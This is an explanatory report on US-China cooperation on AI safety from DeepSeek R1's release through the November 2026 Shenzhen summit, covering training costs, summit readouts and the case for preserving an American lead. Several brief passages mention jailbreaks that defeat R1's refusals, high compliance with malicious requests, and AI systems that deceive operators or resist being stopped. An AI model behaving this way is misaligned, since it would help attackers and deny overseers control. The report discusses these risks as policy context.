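# Cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety since DeepSeek

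## DeepSeek's release and the choice it posed

Cooperation between the United States and China on AI safety means anything the two governments do jointly or in parallel to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, from meetings of officials to treaties. These two countries matter most because their companies build nearly all frontier models, which are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time.

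Officials and researchers had discussed AI safety cooperation between the United States and China before 2025, but the discussion changed that January. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a free model that came close to the best American ones. Some people in the United States concluded that their country had to compete harder. Others concluded that such a small lead could not keep anyone safe, and that Washington needed an agreement with Beijing.

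### What DeepSeek released

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek (2025) announced R1, a language model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. The company said R1 performed on par with o1, a reasoning model that customers could use only through the service of its American developer, OpenAI. DeepSeek released R1 with open weights, publishing the billions of trained numbers that determine its output so that anyone could download, run and modify the model. A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by the time *Nature* published a peer-reviewed account of it later that year.

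The license also allowed distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, which can cheaply pass on some of the original model's abilities. DeepSeek had already used this method to make six smaller models, which it released with R1.

R1 grew out of V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described how they got from one to the other. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a model produces attempts and a reward signal makes the successful ones more likely. The team gave V3's base version problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model generated 16 attempts, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer in the required format. The algorithm then compared every attempt with the others on the same problem:

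advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose, ignoring format, that four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other twelve earn 0. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the right ones more likely. The model received no worked examples of good reasoning at this stage, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It also wrote longer answers and checked its earlier steps more often.

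The answers from that experimental model, R1-Zero, were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, the team trained a model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. They next trained it on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

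The description of R1 as "on par with o1" was fair in mathematics but less so elsewhere. Guo and colleagues reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME against o1's 79.2%, and that the two models were almost level in competitive programming. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and on short factual questions (30.1% against 47.0%). The o1 figures came from OpenAI's own reports because the team had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

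### What the training cost

The price attracted as much attention as the scores. Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, is the largest physical input to a frontier model. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

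DeepSeek did this work on H800s, chips that the American company Nvidia developed for the Chinese market in response to export controls. These US rules restrict the sale of advanced chips, chip-making tools and some AI services to China. Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's H800s before restrictions on them took effect, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

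The company's own papers give these figures, all at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Training data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
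| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1, total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The arithmetic is consistent. Training R1-Zero, for example, took 512 chips about 198 hours, or about 101,000 chip-hours. But the $5.6 million covers only one successful run. DeepSeek-AI stated that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also prices chips as if DeepSeek had rented them by the hour, so it does not reflect the cost of owning a cluster of 2,048 H800s and employing the people who run it. The $294,000 for R1 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3, and it omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model with a different chip, the A100. The Decoder reported outside estimates for the whole V3 project ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

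Press reports often compare DeepSeek's figures with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. CTV News, for example, reported that in 2023 he had put the cost of "foundational model training" at "much more" than $100 million. It is unclear whether Altman meant a single run, so the two numbers may measure different things. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers a better comparison, using chip-hours for both models. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta with similar or lower scores than V3, took 30.84 million hours to train on the more powerful H100 chip, eleven times as many hours as V3.

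The efficiency was real, even if the widely quoted cost was misleading. Much of it came from published engineering methods, such as a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a fraction of the network processes each token. American companies could apply the same methods to far larger stocks of chips. Some of V3's ability may also have come from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers generated by those models, though they wrote that they had not added such material on purpose.

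### How investors reacted

On January 27, a week after the release, Nvidia's share price fell by nearly 17% and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Nvidia lost more than $589 billion in market value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Nusca (2025) reported in *Fortune* that this was the largest one-day loss by any company in US history. Investors feared that demand for chips would fall if a near-frontier model needed so few.

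The cost figure behind that fear was already a month old when Nvidia's share price fell. DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December, and the January version of the R1 paper gave no cost. The $294,000 figure appeared only with the *Nature* article. R1 added a product the public could try and a score to compare with OpenAI's. The fall in Nvidia's price is good evidence of how much R1 surprised people, but not of how close Chinese developers had come to American ones.

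DeepSeek released its newest model, V4.1-Flash-1017, in October 2026. It scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5, a composite of nine tests, according to Yang (2026). When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) published the index that month, Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, led with 58, and another Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

### Two conclusions from one event

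The argument for competing harder starts from the fact that R1 came close to o1 even though DeepSeek's chips were inferior to those its American rivals could buy. With equal chips, Chinese developers might draw level or pull ahead, and the country with the strongest models could expect military and economic advantages and a large say in how the world uses AI. On this view, the United States should tighten export controls, guard its companies' secrets and build faster. A remark by DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, lent support to this argument. He said that money was not his company's difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

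Advocates of an agreement also started from how close American and Chinese models had become. They argued that a lead makes a country safer only if it lasts long enough to test a model before rivals match it, or to slow down if the tests go badly. R1 appeared about five weeks after the version of o1 that DeepSeek compared it with, and anyone could download it. If dangerous abilities spread that fast, American safety rules protect people only from American models. Protection from Chinese models depends on decisions in Beijing and Hangzhou, which US law does not reach but an agreement might.

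Both arguments rely heavily on one data point. Release dates are a rough guide to a lead, since a company may hold a finished model for months before selling it. The evidence on export controls is also thinner than it looked in January 2025. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concluded that controls cannot completely prevent a country from developing near-frontier models, and V3 supports that. This is a weaker claim than that controls do not work, because delaying a rival by a year would still be a useful effect. DeepSeek also trained V3 on chips it had obtained before the relevant restrictions applied, so V3 does not show what effect those restrictions would have.

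The United States could in principle act on both conclusions by keeping its chips from China while negotiating about shared dangers, but the two aims conflict when China asks for chips in return. People who think the American lead in compute is decisive will not trade it for promises, while those who expect it to fade have reason to bargain before it loses its value. Almost every position on an agreement therefore depends partly on how large the lead is and how long it can last, and people were still arguing about both when the two governments held their 2026 summits.

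### What an agreement might be about

"AI safety" covers dangers that have little in common, and an agreement that works against one may be useless against another. Three kinds of danger come up repeatedly.

Misuse by non-state actors means criminals, terrorists or other non-government groups using AI to do serious harm, for instance by making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. R1 is a mild example of the problem. Guo and colleagues warned that jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's refusals, could get it to give plans for making explosives, and that further training could remove its protections. They rated its built-in safety as moderate, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better when combined with a separate risk control system. But anyone who downloads the weights and runs the model themselves can leave that system out. An attacker has no reason to care which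 country a model comes from. Strict safeguards on one country's models therefore achieve little if the other's give the same help, so each government has a stake in the other's rules.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and cannot readily be stopped. It can happen without an outside attacker and could begin inside one company's data center, with a model the public has never seen, so an agreement that covered only released products would miss it. A useful agreement would have to cover training and internal testing, which companies guard most closely and governments may regard as military secrets. Competition makes the danger worse if it leads developers to cut testing short. The likelihood of losing control is also more disputed than that of terrorism, and a government that thinks it remote will give up little to prevent it.

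Governments themselves operate the systems that could cause a military accident or escalation. A program that scans for missile launches might raise a false alarm, or one side might mistake an intrusion by an autonomous hacking tool for the start of an attack. Automation gives commanders less time to discover such mistakes. The remedies resemble those of the Cold War: direct lines between capitals, notice of exercises, and rules that keep a human in charge of certain decisions. None of these limits how capable a model may be, so the two governments could adopt them without slowing their race to build more capable models.

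### Four forms it might take

The four possible arrangements differ in how firmly they tie the two governments to each other. One measure, testing frontier models for their ability to help make biological weapons, can illustrate all of them.

Dialogue is the weakest form of cooperation. Officials or scientists meet, compare their tests and explain what results would alarm them, but neither side takes on any obligations. Talks can still correct false beliefs about what the other government fears, and they can produce practical tools such as an incident channel, a direct line for warning the other government of a serious AI incident.

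In parallel action, each side takes a safety measure for its own reasons, not in exchange for the other doing the same. Washington and Beijing might each require domestic developers to run the biological tests to protect its own population. Neither would have much incentive to cheat, because a government that dropped the tests would expose its own people. But parallel action cannot produce a measure that a government would adopt only if its rival did too, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

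A political commitment is a public promise between governments that has no legal force. For example, the two presidents might declare that no company in either country will release a model that fails the tests. Leaders can make such a promise quickly, without a vote in the US Senate, and breaking it does some damage to their reputation. But a successor can drop it immediately, and the wording is often loose enough for each side to claim to have complied.

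A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, usually with rules for checking compliance. In the testing example, a treaty could define the tests, require both governments to block any model that fails, and let inspectors from one country examine results in the other. This is the only one of the four designed for cases in which each side would gain by cheating. It is also the slowest to negotiate, and it depends on each side being able to verify that the other is complying, which legal force alone does not ensure. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is legally binding but has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons program for years despite having signed it.

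## What the two governments have agreed so far

By early December 2026, the United States and China had held talks and made political commitments on AI, but they had no binding agreement. Neither government had published a signed joint text on AI.

Most of the record consists of readouts, the summaries each government publishes after a meeting. A government can include points in its readout that the other side never accepted and omit points that it accepted itself. A point that appears in both readouts is therefore better evidence of an agreement than a point in only one, and an official's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than either.

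### Woodside and Geneva

On November 15, 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They did not set a date or agenda.

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. It was the first formal meeting on AI between the two governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science ministry and several economic and internet regulators. The American side raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side objected to export controls on chips. Each government described the meeting as constructive in its own readout,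 but they issued no joint statement and announced no project.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that the United States sent technical experts to the talks to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) similarly reports that Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and soon turned to the controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in that article that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap."

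Both accounts come from the American side, but the suspicion is easy to understand. The United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and its diplomats were now asking China to worry about the models trained on such chips. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese officials saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done, while the Americans wanted a specialized channel for managing risk. Diplomats can help steady a relationship without the technical training needed to compare test results.

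The governments later agreed to hold a second round. They did not hold it before Biden left office.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents at the APEC summit in Lima, Peru, in November 2024. The White House announced that both sides wanted to keep "human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons." Geopolitechs noted that this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

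This political commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the systems that inform it. An AI program could still read satellite data, report an incoming attack and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. If that person had ten minutes and no other source of information, the program would largely determine the decision without any breach of the commitment. *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes the accord as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which is broader than the sentence the White House published.

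The commitment also includes no verification measures and does not cover conventional weapons. Some Chinese specialists want to build on it. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and proposes more detailed controls, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He also wants to extend the commitment to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia.

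Neither government gave up much in Lima, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Sullivan valued the statement mainly as a precedent, calling it "a breaking of the seal." He advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue.

### The freeze, and how Mythos ended it

Donald Trump took office on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek announced R1. His administration was lukewarm about talks on AI safety, Geopolitechs wrote, and its dealings with China over AI centered on chips and compute. Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in South Korea that October, but by the spring of 2026, almost two years after the Geneva meeting, their officials had not resumed the AI talks.

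Some Chinese specialists were asking for more contact in early 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue* records that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called in January for the official dialogue to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed minds in Washington. The model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software that Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organizations. Banks, hospitals and power companies in both countries run much of the same software, so a criminal group with such a model could threaten both countries at once. After DeepSeek's R1, it also seemed possible that a Chinese company would soon release a model similar to Mythos.

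In a CNBC interview (transcribed by Geopolitechs) around the time of the May summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Mythos a "step function jump," meaning a sudden rise in ability, and said he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months. He said the two countries would discuss best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models." An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, also cited Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing.

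This evidence is circumstantial. Trump and Xi had planned to meet before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the Chinese calls for dialogue also came earlier. Mythos probably explains why the American side put AI on the agenda, and why it first defined the problem as criminals and terrorists obtaining powerful models.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15. China's foreign ministry announced afterward that he and Xi had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that a ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated this on May 19. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit on May 17, but Geopolitechs observed that the White House had not formally announced an AI dialogue; the American confirmation came from interviews.

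In those interviews, Bessent and Trump differed on how much to expect. Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other," though he added that "we want to have some guardrails."

The two sides may also have had different subjects in mind. Bessent spoke of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The Chinese announcement did not specify a scope, but before the summit Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had proposed that the two countries "check brakes before setting off." *China-US launch AI dialogue* pointed out that this leaves room for a wider range of safety issues.

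The two presidents signed nothing on AI in Beijing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). They agreed only to hold talks, which were then delayed. Bessent had said the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. On July 21, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that officials were aiming for September and had not settled the dates.

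The first reported exchange took place in New York on September 20, during trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American team, which included US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave no details of what they discussed about AI. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

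American security officials had met with Chinese diplomats in Geneva. In New York, both governments relied on economic officials who already met regularly, so the two sides were better matched. This also put AI safety in the same negotiations as tariffs and farm purchases, where either side might try to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another.

### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. On the day of the summit, Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)," his administration's name for all AI, would be a big topic. He added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and said China's position was the same. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) carried the remark, citing Bloomberg.

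Xi sounded more interested in safeguards than Trump did. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quoted Xi as telling Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI."

Despite Trump's prediction, the summit produced the first written terms for the new dialogue. The American version appeared late on September 25 in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. The Chinese version followed the next day in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), where AI came seventh, just before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The two passages on AI match almost line by line:

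| Subject | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next session | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
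| Incident channel | They "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments' sentences are so similar that officials almost certainly negotiated the wording, which makes the passage some of the firmest evidence in the record.

The two governments' accounts differ most in what they call the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence." China's foreign ministry wrote "AI" throughout and mentioned no such agreement. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the two terms should cover the same systems. But many people use "superintelligence," written as one word, for AI far beyond human ability.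 Officials who read the American text that way could argue that a failure in an ordinary AI program was not an "SI incident" and required no warning.

The difference over the date is smaller. "By November" would allow a session before November, while "in November" would not. The word "next" suggests that both governments counted the New York talks as the first exchange.

Neither text defines what would count as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. Press reports compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the hotline agreement was more specific. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in 1963 with an annex that specified the cables, the route and the equipment at each end. The September passage on AI is three sentences long. It contains no commitment to test models, restrict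 their release or limit their training, and it does not mention military uses.

The Chinese text also includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." The promise does not mention AI, but a working line between the militaries would help if an automated system caused a false alarm. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts considered the steps important because working groups could keep problems from escalating.

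Officials on each side then described the agreement differently. According to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026), Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue well and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, a commitment that goes further than exchanging views. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stressed the limits in a post that Stan quoted, writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." China, by contrast, wants the United Nations at the center of AI governance.

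### Bessent's speech of November 10

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue nine days before the next summit, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a private group that promotes contact between the two countries. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his prepared remarks.

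Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology." He also confirmed the plan for an incident channel.

This agenda was wider than the one Bessent described in May, when he spoke mainly of non-state actors. Tests before release can also show whether a model deceives its operators or resists their control. The emphasis on human judgment was closer to Xi's language about human control than anything in the September texts. But Bessent was describing a US official's expectations, which do not bind China.

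He also cautioned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences and that their approaches would not always converge. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) shows that the AI dialogue was part of a larger program of new trade and investment boards.

The speech left the dialogue's status unclear. The White House had written in September that the two countries "established" it. In November, Bessent said they were still establishing it, according to Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that there was no public explanation of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

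### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the APEC summit. They talked for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on advanced chips.

China's readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), has one sentence on AI in its summary of Xi's remarks. Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate, to prevent AI's security risks and to "ensure that AI is always under human control." The term "super intelligence" appears only in the summary of Trump's remarks, among fields for more cooperation that include farm products and energy. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but the readout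 does not connect that plan with AI.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and he ranked this among the main achievements of the trip. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

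Bessent's wording leaves the scope open. At one point he spoke of "any military decisions," at others of "major" actions or operations. A rule for any decision would cover a drone's choice of target or a defensive program that reacts to a cyberattack within milliseconds, while a rule for major operations might cover only the order to begin an attack. "Involved" is also weaker than "control," the word used in the 2024 nuclear statement, since an officer who watches a screen and can press a stop button is involved. Still, Bessent's version also covers uses of force other than nuclear weapons. If China accepts it, it would be the broadest military commitment on AI that the two countries have made.

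China's readout does not confirm Bessent's statement. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with a rule on military decisions, but the readout does not mention weapons or armed forces. The statement is best treated as one participant's account of an oral understanding.

Trump's own description was vaguer. He spoke to NBC of "minimum guardrails" for AI but did not define them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented them as something the leaders had agreed to establish. By November 20 he was also saying that he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026). In September, by contrast, he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

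On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, however, Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A president can want a few understandings with China and still oppose an international regulator, and Kratsios had taken much the same position in September. But without a list of the guardrails, nobody outside the two governments can tell whether they include anything beyond the dialogue, the incident channel and the military point.

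It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. On November 17 EconoTimes still described the talks as due. China's readout of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no separate session, and there is no known public report of one. Officials could have met without announcing it, or the governments could count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. But China's Commerce Ministry publicized the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, held by video on November 13, according to Ng, so it would be odd to keep quiet about a formal session on AI.

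Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They have urgent trade business to settle there because their tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027. The AI dialogue has no comparable deadline now that November has passed.

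## The case for keeping the American lead first

When Trump agreed to the AI dialogue in September 2026, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Some people who worry much more than Trump about AI's dangers also put the lead first. They argue that advanced AI may determine which countries hold military and economic power, so an authoritarian state must not get it first. They add that a lead gives the United States time to make its models safe, and that China will negotiate seriously only when it is behind.

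Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the fullest case for this view. He first responded to DeepSeek a week after it released R1 and has amended his position several times since.

### Why a lead might decide so much

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025, Amodei argued that R1 had made export controls more important. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year as developers found cheaper methods. He also judged that V3 was worse than the American models of a year earlier, and that the gap was what halving their training budget would produce. Together, these estimates implied that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 should have cost just under $4 million,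 and DeepSeek reported $5.6 million. V3 was therefore good engineering but did not break the trend.

This result depends on the guess about how fast costs fall. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have cost about $9 million, so DeepSeek would have beaten the trend. But Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, and the older estimate left out better hardware.

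Amodei's next step, which does not depend on the exact rate, was that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the same money or more to train better models instead of buying fewer chips. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar," but he doubted the balance would last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China did not have them, the world would be "unipolar" at least for a while, and because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

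Amodei concluded that well-enforced export controls would determine which of these two worlds came about. He wrote that smugglers might hide $1 billion worth of chips, but probably not $10 billion or $100 billion worth. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, also called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor the United States could control.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei imagined a data center holding the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy, 10 million on drone manufacture and 10 million on weapons research. He suggested that a country with such AI facing one three years behind might be like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

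The comparison illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it. Better evidence is Claude Mythos's skill at hacking. *2028* (2026), a policy paper Anthropic published while Trump was in Beijing that May, pointed out that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it. That supports a serious but temporary advantage in one field. Amodei presented the durable advantage only as a possibility, and it depends on how quickly AI can improve itself and how long rivals take to copy the results.

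### Why it matters who is ahead

Amodei described DeepSeek's staff as "smart, curious researchers" but said they were "beholden to an authoritarian government" with a record of human rights violations and aggression abroad. He wrote that this government would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the United States in AI. He wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

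Anthropic described how AI could strengthen a dictatorship. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited how far they could go, but AI systems might do that work instead. The company cited facial recognition in Xinjiang and wrote that China's military was already using DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

The same mechanism could work in a democracy. Amodei warned in June 2026 that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would object to, and he proposed banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic law enforcement. An American lead therefore protects liberty only if courts, legislators and voters can control what American officials and companies do with it. This part of the argument strongly supports keeping China from leading, but it doesn't support leaving American developers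 unregulated.

### How a lead could buy time

In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that if the United States had a two-year lead, its developers could spend six months of it on safety work and still be ahead. Anthropic later added that in a close race companies feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

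The larger the American lead, the longer American developers could pause and still be ahead. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on Biden's National Security Council, put the lead at eight months in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit. If American developers stopped for six months while Chinese developers kept going, only two months would remain. McGuire thought much tighter export controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months, which would leave at least a year after the same pause.

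Anthropic also offered evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an updated version of R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the claim that the world is safer with American companies ahead, but they do not show that those companies would use a longer lead to work on safety.

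American AI developers' closest competitors are other American companies. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observed that technology leaders often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, although the fiercest pressure seems to come "from one another." An 18-month lead over DeepSeek does not let Anthropic slow down if OpenAI is a few weeks behind. To turn a national lead into time for testing, the United States would need rules that bind all its developers at once.

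In June 2026, Amodei proposed rules that would have independent testers examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

### Whether China bargains only from behind

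McGuire argued that China's leaders fear falling further behind the United States more than they fear terrorists with AI. He wrote that they see safety talks as a way to get chips, and cited the 2024 Geneva meeting as an example. Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some think that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. These strategists would see an agreement to limit AI the same way.

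He therefore expected no effective agreement as long as China thought it could catch up and did not fear punishment for cheating. If the American lead were wide and growing, Beijing would want limits on American AI for its own protection. It would also be more likely to comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect violations and retaliate.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this theory mixed support. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. The first agreements to limit both countries' long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. McGuire's own example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, after which the two governments took only nine months to agree on a hotline and a partial ban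 on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union was behind then, but it had been behind for years, and he credits the crisis with the change.

McGuire could reply that the Soviet Union refused in 1946 because it expected to catch up, and that a lead has to look permanent to have the effect he describes. That condition would be hard to meet. He wrote that China believed it could overcome the eight-month gap, and a rival that sees the gap widening may also spend more on its own chips.

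### No new rules

People who want to keep the lead disagree about what the government should do. Trump at first thought it should mostly leave the industry alone. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety." He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he advised other governments not to rely on authoritarian states for their AI infrastructure.

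The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its first line said the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI," according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centers faster and buying more AI for the government. But it also recommended stricter enforcement of export controls and government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks.

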